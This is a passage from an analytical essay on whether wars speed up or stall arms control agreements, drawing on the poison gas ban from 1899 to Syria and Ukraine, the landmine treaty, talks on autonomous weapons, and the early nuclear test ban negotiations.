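# Do wars speed up or stall international agreements on new technology?

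## The question and the terms it needs

Arms control usually means agreements between states that might fight each other to limit the weapons they make, hold or use. Such agreements are uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The timing of these agreements is plainly related to war, but it is hard to say how, and the history of one treaty shows why.

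In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel mines, according to Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*. The treaty followed a decade of wars that left landmines in the fields and roads of countries such as Bosnia and Angola. Poland left the treaty on 20 February 2026, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland had already left. All five cited Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Abramson's (2026) *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Wars seem to have helped create the ban, but the invasion of Ukraine has since weakened it.

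People who want international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree on this question too. Some expect governments to do nothing serious until a war shows the public what the technology can do. Others think a war would be the worst time to seek rules, because a government that is fighting, or expects to be, will not give up anything that might help it win.

### Why war might help, and why it might not

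The best-known reason to hope that a war will speed up an agreement is revulsion. Governments find it hard to defend a weapon that has filled hospitals, and ministers who ignored the subject for years need a position on it. Use in war also settles questions of fact, because it produces casualty lists. Before then, people can only forecast a weapon's effects, and its makers usually have the best forecasts.

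Fear of the next war influences leaders more than the public. Sonde (2023), in *The fallacies of the arms control debate in times of tension*, argues that this is true of nuclear weapons. She writes that war and tension "often act as a wake-up call", and one of her main examples is the treaty limiting nuclear tests that followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Victors can simply dictate terms. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 essay by John Maurer, lists Sparta tearing down the walls of Athens, Rome disarming Carthage, and the Treaty of Versailles limiting German forces. Vaynman also counts treaties of this kind as arms control. They are a poor model for rules that the strongest states are supposed to accept themselves.

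Arguments of this sort usually depend on a particular event, such as an atrocity, the first use of a weapon, or a near-disaster. Here, "shock" means such an event, and "lag" means the time between it and an agreed text. If war speeds agreement, some agreed texts should trace back to shocks, and the lags should be short.

The opposing argument is that weapons are useful in war, which makes states less willing to limit them. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, mocks the belief that hostile opponents are "willing to limit the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". It is describing rivals in general, but the point applies even more strongly to rivals at war. In *Poland: Notification of Withdrawal* (2025), which the United Nations circulated to the mine treaty's members, the Polish government argued that an attacker could exploit the "military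 asymmetry" created by Poland's own restraint. Battlefield evidence also works against limits when a weapon turns out to win battles, because governments order more of it even as its casualties are reported.

War also tightens secrecy. A year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, then the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The other obstacles are practical ones. Enemies may refuse to sit down together, and a foreign ministry running a war has few people to spare for a working group in Geneva. These look weaker to me than they sound

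, since multilateral talks put dozens of states in one hall, where two enemies can ignore each other for years.

Both claims can be true of the same war. The five states that left the mine treaty all border Russia. Abramson adds that the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined it in the year those five gave notice.

### During a war, after it, or after a near miss

Much of the argument is confused because people use "war" for three different situations. An active war is large-scale fighting during negotiations, and a state fighting in it is a belligerent. After a war, the fighting has stopped, the outcome is known, and there is a record of the weapon's use. A crisis that stops short of major combat, like the Cuban missile crisis, causes widespread fear, but no army in the field needs the weapon immediately.

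None of Sonde's examples is a deal between states at war with each other. The test ban followed a crisis, the Outer Space Treaty came out of a technological race, and the deep cuts in nuclear arsenals came as the Cold War was ending. They are decent evidence that fear helps states reach agreements, but they provide little evidence about how fighting affects such agreements.

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, conclude that there is "no perfect moment for arms control", because states have signed agreements in good times and bad. Their example from bad times is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Their example from calmer times is SALT I, the superpowers' 1972 accords on strategic arms. They judge the times by relations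 between the two parties. But American forces were still fighting in Vietnam in 1972, and Soviet forces were in Afghanistan in 1987, so each deal had a signatory that was at war, though not with the other signatory. "Wartime" can describe both this situation and a war between the signatories.

Vaynman's book gives a reason to expect the three situations to differ. She argues that rivals become more likely to sign agreements with serious monitoring when they grow less sure of each other, often because of upheaval in one side's domestic politics. A government that is 90 percent certain the other side will cheat won't seek a deal, but one that puts the odds closer to even will find a deal with strong inspections worth the risk. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and the INF Treaty followed in December. An active war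 presumably makes each side more certain about the other, while a defeat or a change of government could make them less certain. Extending the argument from domestic politics to war is an inference, though, and deserves only modest weight.

### Kinds of limit

Any rule on a particular weapon adds to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Among other things, this law requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it applies to new weapons too. States that oppose a proposed weapons treaty often argue that existing law already covers the weapon.

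A use ban forbids using a weapon but may leave states free to make and keep it. A possession limit restricts making, testing, holding or deploying it. The mine treaty does both. Its members promise never to use anti-personnel mines and never to "develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer" them (treaty text reproduced in an anniversary leaflet, Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2017). A use ban constrains a state little until it fights, when it takes full effect at once. A possession limit constrains a state every year, and the state enters its next war without a stockpile of the weapon.

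A political declaration is a published commitment by governments that has no legal force. One example is the 2022 declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will credits to an independent process outside the established forums. Declarations need no ratification, so governments can make them quickly and drop them without the six months' notice that Poland had to give.

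Verification means the ways in which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, from satellite photographs to inspectors at the factory gate.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

Many of the talks on limiting particular weapons have taken place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 member states meet in Geneva. The convention is a framework, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Its five protocols contain the rules, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and unexploded munitions. The 1995 laser protocol bans use and transfer, and states adopted it before anyone had used such a weapon, which is evidence against the view that states agree to limits only after an atrocity.

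The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, shows that this rests more on habit than on law. In 1980 the delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later protocols must be adopted in the same way, and members came to read that as requiring consensus. In 1995 the UN's lawyers said that a failure to choose a voting method did not bind later meetings. Rosert proposes a two-thirds majority instead, though she grants that consensus has merits, chiefly that states are more likely to obey rules they all accepted.

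Supporters of a ban who cannot get past the veto can leave the forum and negotiate a treaty elsewhere, but the reluctant military powers are then likely to stay out of it. Supporters did this for landmines in the Ottawa process of 1997 and for cluster munitions in the Oslo process of 2007 and 2008. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged the same course for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has discussed these weapons under the CCW since 2017. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at a conference in November 2026, Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference agreed to "elaborate" an "instrument" instead, although most states there wanted a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous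 weapons* (2026) adds that the members put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding.

### Why proof of compliance is dangerous

Even willing governments run into a problem with inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the fact that two rivals who arm to keep level with each other would both save money by agreeing not to. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why they fail to agree, because each could prove its good behaviour by letting the other inspect. But inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn things that would help their own forces attack it.

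In their model, state B may arm in secret while state A watches. In each period B can pay a cost k for a chance λ of getting the new weapon. If the attempt fails, A notices it with probability τ, which stands for the quality of the monitoring. S is the value that a deal saves the two of them, G is how much better off B would be armed than punished, and δ, a number below 1, is the weight they give to the next period. A can offer B enough to keep it honest when

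δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most B can lose, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is detected. The right side is the expected gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises the left side, so for any given expected gain there is a minimum τ below which B's promise is not credible. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

Opening up raises τ, but it also improves A's prospects if A attacks or builds up its own forces. Beyond some level of openness, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and B, foreseeing this, will not open that far. This upper limit on openness is the security requirement. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the minimum is below this limit. If inspections gave A no such advantage, the two sides would always reach a deal in the model, however great the temptation to cheat.

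The game in this model ends when war begins, so the model cannot describe bargaining between belligerents. Its logic does suggest that as war approaches, the forbidden weapon becomes more valuable, which raises the minimum, and the layout of a base becomes more valuable to the enemy, which lowers the ceiling.

The historical evidence is good. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and this mistake contributed to the invasion of 2003. Egel and Vaynman stress that the trade-off can ease. Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that they needed less secrecy than they had thought, and by then satellites let each superpower count some of the other's weapons without entering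 its territory.

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large and don't look like anything civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want to limit the valuable civilian ones. Both points are relevant to AI. Bans on use avoid much of the problem, because states can detect a gas attack without inspecting depots, although they may well dispute who fired the shells.

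### Why the failures count

Sonde's examples, and the ones Egel and Vaynman use for good times and bad, are all completed agreements. They can show that agreement is possible when relations are terrible, but not whether war makes it more or less likely, because they leave out every war after which nobody signed anything. A fair test also needs talks that produced no text, texts that governments signed and then shelved, and treaties that lost members as the next war approached.

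Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, which they could count by spying on one another. They failed to limit armies and air forces, Coe and Vaynman find, because France insisted on inspections and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how weak its forces were. A study of only the successful agreements would therefore overstate how far the First World War led the great powers to disarm.

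## Poison gas from the First World War to Syria

### A ban on a weapon nobody had used

In 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague and failed to agree on limits to their armies and armaments, but they did agree on some rules for the conduct of war, including one on a weapon that no army had yet used. *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, as published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), banned its parties from using projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The ban applied only in wars between parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the declaration joined the fighting.

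The political scientists Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that delegates accepted the 1899 Hague ban on gas projectiles largely because they didn't think it would matter. The United States refused to sign. According to Zanders (2025), in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the American naval delegate argued that gas was untested, might decide a future war, and need not cause superfluous suffering. Britain followed the American lead and joined only in 1907. The same conference banned poison and poisoned weapons without any discussion. Delegates thought of poison as a primitive practice, and of gas as a product of modern chemistry that might prove useful in the future.

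The French fired tear-gas grenades from August 1914, and the Germans fired shells filled with irritants at Neuve-Chapelle in October and at Bolimów, on the Russian front, in January 1915. These attacks had little effect, according to Faith (2016), in *Gas Warfare*. Then, on 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the trenches opposite. It devastated the unprepared defenders, but the Germans failed to turn the surprise into a victory. Five months later, the British released chlorine at Loos.

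Hansard (1915), the record of British parliamentary debates, reports that on 18 May a member of parliament asked whether any convention forbade releasing gas from cylinders. Tennant, for the government, admitted that the declaration's actual terms covered only projectiles, which cylinders are not, but held that its object was plainly to stop the gas, however an army spread it.

Competition between armies defeated the ban on poison gas. Zanders describes commanders under constant pressure to match the enemy's newest gas, because they could not let their own troops fall behind. Better drafting would not have saved the ban. The declaration was written with artillery and mortar rounds in mind, and Faith notes that these delivered most of the gas used in the war. By its own terms it would have lapsed anyway in April 1917, when the United States, which had never signed, entered the war.

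The ICRC tried to restore a limit during the fighting, appealing to the belligerents on 8 February 1918 to stop using gas. Both sides questioned its motives and accused it of bias, Zanders reports, and the gas war went on until the armistice. This is a single attempt, but about as direct a test of negotiating during an active war as this weapon offers.

Estimates of the toll differ widely, mostly because they cover different armies. Faith gives 496,000 killed and wounded for the four armies with dependable records: 186,000 British, 130,000 French, 107,000 German and 73,000 American. Totals for all armies rely on much rougher numbers, especially for Russia. A fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 1997) gives over a million casualties, including more than 100,000 deaths. The medical review *Trauma-toxicology* gives about 90,000 deaths and 1.3 million people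 injured.

By any of these counts, gas killed a small share of the people it injured. The official British figures list 180,983 soldiers gassed, of whom 6,062 (3.3 percent) died. Documents declassified later showed that such statistics left out whole categories of casualties, but the low death rate became the favourite argument of people who wanted to keep the weapon.

### Versailles, Washington, Geneva

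The Treaty of Versailles, signed in 1919, contained the first new rule on gas, which the victors imposed on Germany. Article 171 treated the use of gas as already prohibited and on that basis forbade Germany to make or import it. Article 172 gave Germany three months to disclose how it had made its explosives and poisons. Together the articles amounted to the first limit on possessing chemical weapons, but the Allies kept their own stocks and factories.

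The motive was commercial as well as military. Before the war Germany had a near-monopoly in dyes and a dominant position in medicines, and the first British draft demanded every chemical process that German firms had used for war production. Woodrow Wilson, the American president, suspected his allies of using the peace talks for commercial gain and resisted. The final text dropped the inspections that Britain had proposed, so the Allies could never be sure that Germany had told them everything.

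The victors' soldiers did not come out of the war thinking gas was special, either. In 1920 Britain raised the subject at the new League of Nations, which passed it to a commission of military officers. The officers found gas cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods commonly employed", and thought it pointless to restrict its production in peacetime.

The argument came to a head at the Washington Naval Conference, which the United States called in November 1921 to halt a race in battleships. A subcommittee of experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan studied gas and, on 6 January 1922, recommended making it legal against soldiers and sailors. They gave reasons that have come up again in later arms talks. They argued that gas was so powerful against an unprepared army that no country would dare rely on an enemy's promise not to use it. They also thought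 nobody could restrict research, or the manufacture of chemicals that industry needed in peacetime. Ordinary explosives gave off poisonous fumes too, so they expected each side would soon accuse the other of cheating. They concluded that the only practical limit was to ban gas attacks on cities.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, set this advice aside and proposed a complete ban on the use of gas. It became Article V of a treaty on submarines and gas that all five powers signed on 6 February 1922. Price and Tannenwald think the other delegations agreed because they saw the article as repeating the Hague and Versailles bans, and because it left everyone free to go on preparing for gas warfare. France then declined to ratify the treaty because it disliked the submarine clauses, and the treaty never entered into force.

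In May 1925 the League opened a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, and the United States proposed a ban on exporting gases for use in war. The delegates could not make the ban work because armies and industry used the same compounds, a problem Vaynman and Volpe now find in almost every technology. States without a chemical industry also objected that the ban would leave them helpless against neighbours who could make their own gas. It also seemed odd to ban trade in these gases when no general treaty in force yet banned their use.

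The conference therefore settled for banning only the use of poison gas. At France's suggestion, it drew up a separate protocol that copied the core of Article V, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War*. Poland, worried by reports of a Soviet germ-warfare programme, persuaded the others to add bacteriological weapons. Delegates signed the Geneva Protocol on 17 June 1925, ten years after Ypres and more than six after the armistice, and it entered into force in February 1928.

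The Protocol is about a page long. It bans the use of gas but leaves states free to develop, make and store it. The parties "agree to be bound as between themselves", which Zanders reads as a contract under which a party that suffers a gas attack may reply in kind, and a party owes nothing to states outside the Protocol, to colonies or to insurgents. Many governments spelled this out when they joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all declared that the Protocol would cease to bind them towards an enemy who broke it, or whose allies did. These reservations turned the Protocol into a promise not to use gas first. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, points out in *Geneva Protocol* that the Protocol also has no verification.

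### Why the Senate waited until 1974

The United States had proposed the ban in 1922 and set off the talks of 1925. It then took half a century to join.

The Senate's foreign relations committee approved the Protocol in 1926, but its opponents had already organized. Amos Fries, the general who ran the army's Chemical Warfare Service, led a campaign that included the chemical industry and the American Chemical Society, according to *U.S. Ratification Failure*, an online history of the episode. The society's members, meeting in Los Angeles, declared the ban a menace to humanity and to American safety, according to an August 1925 press report in New Zealand's newspaper archive Papers Past. Opponents argued that gas was the more humane weapon. They often quoted a comparison, repeated by the reference publisher EBSCO, that a quarter of the soldiers hit by artillery died, against 3 percent of gas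 casualties. Senator David Reed complained that the ban would force Americans to blow up or bayonet enemies they could otherwise have blinded for an hour.

The American Legion, the largest veterans' organisation, also lobbied against the Protocol. Many of its members had been through gas attacks, which counts somewhat against the idea that war teaches people to loathe a weapon. The Protocol's supporters withdrew it from consideration after one day of debate because they feared it would be defeated. After the Second World War, President Truman took it back from the Senate along with other dormant treaties.

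The Vietnam War revived the debate over the Geneva Protocol. American forces used tear gas and chemical herbicides there, and from 1966 communist governments argued at the United Nations that this breached the Protocol. The United States replied that the Protocol did not cover such agents. In December 1969 the General Assembly rejected the American view by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. President Nixon, who had just announced that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate, wanted to ratify it without giving up either agent. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected his interpretation and shelved the Protocol in 1971.

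The deadlock lasted until American troops had left Vietnam. In December 1974 the Ford administration kept its legal position but renounced, as a matter of policy, the first use of herbicides and riot-control agents, except in a few cases such as rescuing downed aircrew. Six days later the Senate unanimously approved the Protocol, together with the 1972 treaty on biological weapons. The Vietnam war put the Protocol back on the agenda but also delayed its approval, because the government would not give up chemicals its army was using.

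### Taboo, victors' interest or a poor weapon

Shells and machine guns killed far more people than gas, yet governments singled out gas. Zanders thinks the usual explanation, revulsion, is wrong about the mood of the time. By 1918 soldiers treated gas as one misery among many, along with rain, rats and shelling. Masks and drill protected them from the worst of it, and peace movements mostly protested against the war as a whole.

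Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* is the best-known account of the ban as a moral prohibition, but it does not attribute the ban to horror alone. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo owes a good deal to luck. The half-forgotten declaration of 1899 let later negotiators pretend that they were only restating old law. In the early 1920s the chemical industry wanted tariffs and the gas-warfare services wanted budgets, so they frightened the public with exaggerated stories about future gas weapons. The public believed them and demanded a ban. Each text then cited the one before it as its justification, until governments took it for granted that gas was unacceptable for a civilised country.

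On this account, the war mattered largely because it made people fear the next one. Writers on air power such as the Italian general Giulio Douhet proposed dropping gas on cities. Ellen Wilkinson, a British member of parliament, warned in 1927 that chemical bombs would leave whole cities "utterly uninhabitable".

The victors' interests explain the Versailles ban on German gas well, but not the general ban, since the victors' own experts wanted to keep the weapon. The two bans are linked, however, because the Allies had declared gas illegal in the Versailles treaty, and Zanders argues that they could not then morally defend a rule that applied only to Germany. Smaller members of the League kept raising the subject until the great powers had to deal with it.

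The bluntest explanation for why modern armies avoid gas is that it doesn't work very well. ACOUP's *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), an essay by the historian Bret Devereaux, argues that an army can protect a soldier from gas with a mask and suit costing about $500, while nothing a soldier can carry will stop a large bomb. Killing many people in the open also takes enormous quantities of gas. Even in the crowded Tokyo subway, about five litres of the nerve agent sarin killed 12 people in 1995. Modern armies try to win by moving fast, and lingering poison slows down the army that uses it. On this view, gas remains useful mainly to weaker armies stuck in static fighting and to governments that want to terrorise civilians.

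Price and Tannenwald reply that military staffs have often rated gas highly and have never agreed that it is useless. They are clearly right about the 1920s, when the experts at Washington thought gas too powerful to give up. Low military value therefore cannot explain why governments signed, but it could explain why so many of them later found the promise easy to keep.

### Ethiopia, China and the gas war that did not happen

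Italy ratified the Protocol in 1928. Ethiopia joined on 7 October 1935, four days after Italy invaded it, so the Protocol bound both countries. According to a SIPRI study of the war, the Italians do not seem to have used gas until an Ethiopian offensive that Christmas blunted their advance and cut some of their supply lines. Italy kept to the ban only while it was winning comfortably. Italian spokesmen argued that Ethiopia was not a civilised nation and had no claim to the rules, whereas the Germans in 1915 had argued that gas was humane.

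Japan used gas in China in the 1930s and early 1940s. It broke no promise under the Protocol, which it ratified only in 1970.

Neither side used gas on the battlefield in Europe during the Second World War, although most of the powers had stockpiled tens of thousands of tons of it. Price and Tannenwald summarise the three reasons given in the standard histories: each side threatened to retaliate; governments and their publics disliked the weapon and felt somewhat bound by the Protocol; and the armies were not ready to use it. They add that the third reason depends on the second, because officers had neglected a weapon that their governments had promised not to use first. Histories also need to explain why the threat of retaliation worked for gas when it did not stop the same governments from firebombing each other's cities, which suggests that something had already set gas apart from other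 weapons.

Devereaux dismisses this, because all the main powers were fighting for survival and escalated as far as they could from early on. He doubts that Stalin, with the Germans close to Moscow, would have held back a war-winning weapon out of scruple or fear of escalation. He thinks gas more likely went unused because no one found a situation in which it would have helped.

The European evidence can't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same outcome. Germany and Britain could retaliate with gas, had issued masks, and regarded each other as civilised, whereas Ethiopia and China could not retaliate in kind, had little protection, and were seen as uncivilised by their attackers. The Pacific war is more useful evidence. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, and Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops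 dug into caves and tunnels. Their claim that there was no threat of retaliation is a little strong, since Japan had gas and was using it in China, but by the last year of the war Japan was in no position to win an exchange. Yet the United States did not use gas. Roosevelt had said in June 1943 that the country would "under no circumstances resort to the use of such weapons" unless an enemy did so first.

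The Pacific case supports Price's argument, at least in part. Elsewhere, the Protocol's record up to 1945 looks like what one would expect from a no-first-use promise, since it held between enemies who could retaliate against each other and failed where the victim could not. Egypt's use of gas in Yemen in the 1960s, which SIPRI also lists, fits this pattern.

### Iraq, Halabja and the 1993 convention

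Iran joined the Geneva Protocol in 1929 and Iraq in 1931. During their war of 1980 to 1988, Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents on what Devereaux calls the largest scale since the First World War. A table compiled by SGR, a British group of scientists, suggests around 100,000 Iranian casualties and 20,000 deaths from nerve agents, with a question mark beside each number.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just taken, with poison gas. Most accounts, including SGR's, put the dead at about 5,000, though Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* gives over 12,000. The Protocol was a contract between states, so it was doubtful whether it protected the victims, who were Iraq's own citizens.

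Other governments did little about Iraq's use of gas during its war with Iran. In May 1988 the UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in the conflict without naming Iraq, and called on both sides to refrain. Iraq did not admit to using gas until the last year of the war, when its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said that it was defending its homeland and told his critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, sees the tepid response as part of an old pattern of industrial states quietly tolerating gas outside their own part of the world. Many of these states also wanted Iran to lose.

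Attitudes changed soon after the Iran-Iraq ceasefire of August 1988. In September, Ronald Reagan asked the UN General Assembly for a conference to restore respect for the Geneva Protocol, and 149 states met in Paris in January 1989. They condemned the use of chemical weapons. According to Zanders, the understanding that the ban also covers civil wars dates from that meeting. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993.

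The convention goes much further than the Protocol. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, so they give up the right to retaliate with them. They must declare and destroy any they have, and inspectors from the new Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague check that they do. The convention also solves the problem that defeated the delegates of 1925. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in quantities that fit that purpose. Zanders traces this test back to a British draft of 1933.

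The inspections also raised the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, that whatever an inspector learns could help an attacker. The convention addresses this through "managed access", under which a state facing a surprise inspection must let the inspectors in but may cover up sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

Price treats the convention as the world's answer to Iraq, and its text did follow Halabja by less than five years. But negotiators in Geneva had been working on a chemical weapons treaty throughout the 1980s, and other events probably did as much to finish it. The Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections in 1987, and by the end of 1991 the Cold War was over. In May 1991, after a war against Iraq in which coalition troops had expected to face gas, President Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small stockpile and the right to retaliate. Halabja gave the talks urgency,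 but without the thaw between the superpowers they seem unlikely to have produced a treaty with inspectors.

Some Arab governments refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, arguing that Israel had nuclear weapons and nobody was asking it to give them up. Price and Tannenwald observe that these governments were complaining about a double standard and that none of them defended the use of gas. Iraq joined only in 2009.

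### Ghouta and the disarming of Syria

Syria was one of the few states still outside the Chemical Weapons Convention when its civil war began in 2011, though it had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1968. On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from 400 to 1,400. UN inspectors, who were already in Damascus investigating earlier allegations, confirmed that sarin had been used. They had no mandate to say who had fired it, and the government and the rebels each denied responsibility.

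A year earlier President Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line. Ten days after the attack he said he had decided on air strikes and would ask Congress to approve them. Britain's parliament had already voted against taking part, and approval in Congress looked doubtful. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria hand over its chemical weapons instead. The American and Russian foreign ministers, John Kerry and Sergei Lavrov, agreed a framework in Geneva on 14 September. It gave Syria a week to list its stocks and set a deadline in the first half of 2014 for eliminating them. Syria applied to join the convention the same day, 24 days after the attack.

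Ships carried the last of Syria's roughly 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals out of the country in June 2014, while its government was still fighting a civil war. Few arms agreements have moved so fast. But the deal was imposed by the United States, which was threatening to bomb Syria, and Russia, which was protecting it. Syria made no mutual bargain with the people it was fighting, so the deal resembles the Treaty of Versailles more than the Geneva Protocol. It also needed no new rules, because the Chemical Weapons Convention and its inspectors had existed for 16 years and Syria had only to join.

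That October, Price argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo. He drew on a theory that judges a norm by how violators justify themselves and how others respond, rather than by whether anyone breaks it. In Syria both sides denied using gas, governments and the public were outraged, and no other state showed any sign of using it. Price also noted that some 100,000 people had already died in Syria by conventional means, yet no country had seriously considered intervening until gas killed a fraction of that number. Critics such as the political scientist Charli Carpenter found the contrast troubling and wondered whether outrage at gas made other atrocities easier to get away with. Price answered that without the taboo nobody would have acted at all, and the evidence he had then supported him.

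Syria's disarmament in 2013 looks less successful now. It removed most of the sarin from a collapsing country, which was valuable, but it did not end chemical warfare there. The Syrian government had not declared everything, and it went on using chemical weapons until 2018. A nerve-agent attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed around 90 people in April 2017. Syrian forces also turned to chlorine, the gas used at Ypres. States need chlorine to purify water, so the convention allows it for peaceful purposes but forbids its use as a weapon. The United States bombed a Syrian airfield after Khan Shaykhun, and it struck again in 2018 with Britain and France after an attack on Douma. OPCW investigators later attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

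### Chemical agents in Ukraine

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. In May 2024 the United States accused Russian forces in Ukraine of using chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies had used in the First World War. RealClearWire's *Russia May Risk the Use of Nerve Agents in Its War* (2024) listed reports of rockets and modified grenades, but acknowledged that concrete proof was scarce at that point and that nobody had confirmed a casualty from chloropicrin specifically.

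The evidence is firmer for CS, a milder agent that police use as tear gas. In November 2024 the OPCW reported finding it in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region, and samples from other sites also contained it the following year. The convention allows CS for domestic riot control but forbids it as a method of warfare, a use that the United States had defended as legal during the Vietnam War. The OPCW was not asked to say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence agencies blamed Russia and said that its troops were also using chloropicrin. Russia denies the accusations.

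Armies use tear gas at the front to drive soldiers out of dugouts and into the open, where shells and drones can kill them. Its use in Ukraine is a breach by a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the strictest weapons ban there is, but it has drawn far less attention than the Ghouta attack did. The convention has nonetheless kept its members, including the five states that left the mine treaty because of Russia, even though Russia is accused of breaking the convention.

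## The Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 test ban

People who think a crisis can push rivals into an agreement usually mention Cuba. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles there. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, eventually removed the missiles. Nine months later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear tests, the first agreement to regulate the superpowers' nuclear competition.

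The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war, but their armies did not fight each other. Allison (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, reports that Kennedy privately put the risk of nuclear war at between one in three and even. The crisis is also uncertain evidence of how fear of war affects agreements, because governments had been working on a test ban for years before the Soviet Union sent missiles to Cuba.

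### Fallout and the first talks

The campaign for a test ban started after the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini atoll in the Pacific on 28 February 1954 (1 March at the test site). Its designers expected a force equal to eight million tons of TNT, but the actual force was about fifteen million, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Fallout made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. It also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death.

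Testing continued despite growing public alarm. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents, count 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The Soviet Union first proposed a ban in May 1955, in a package that also required the closure of all foreign military bases, which Washington was never going to accept. President Eisenhower worried about America's image, telling his advisers in 1954, "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers."

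Serious work on a test ban began in 1958. In March the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, and that summer scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect tests in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. Eisenhower offered a one-year halt to testing the day after they finished. Negotiations opened on 31 October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then suspended testing for almost three years.

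The talks soon stalled over underground tests, because a small one looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, while the Soviets at first wanted a veto over each visit and regarded the inspectors as spies. The Soviets had some grounds for suspicion, since Eisenhower privately valued inspections partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. The talks thus faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which the access that proves compliance also exposes secrets.

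A mistake made matters worse in January 1959, when the Americans announced that their latest tests showed many more earthquakes resembling explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed. The Soviets rightly objected. The US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but its analysis was so secret that the error took years to find. Meanwhile Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked out that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge cavity. A ten-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres, and although one of the government's advisers doubted that anyone could dig it, opponents of a ban still used the idea.

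### The summit that a spy plane wrecked

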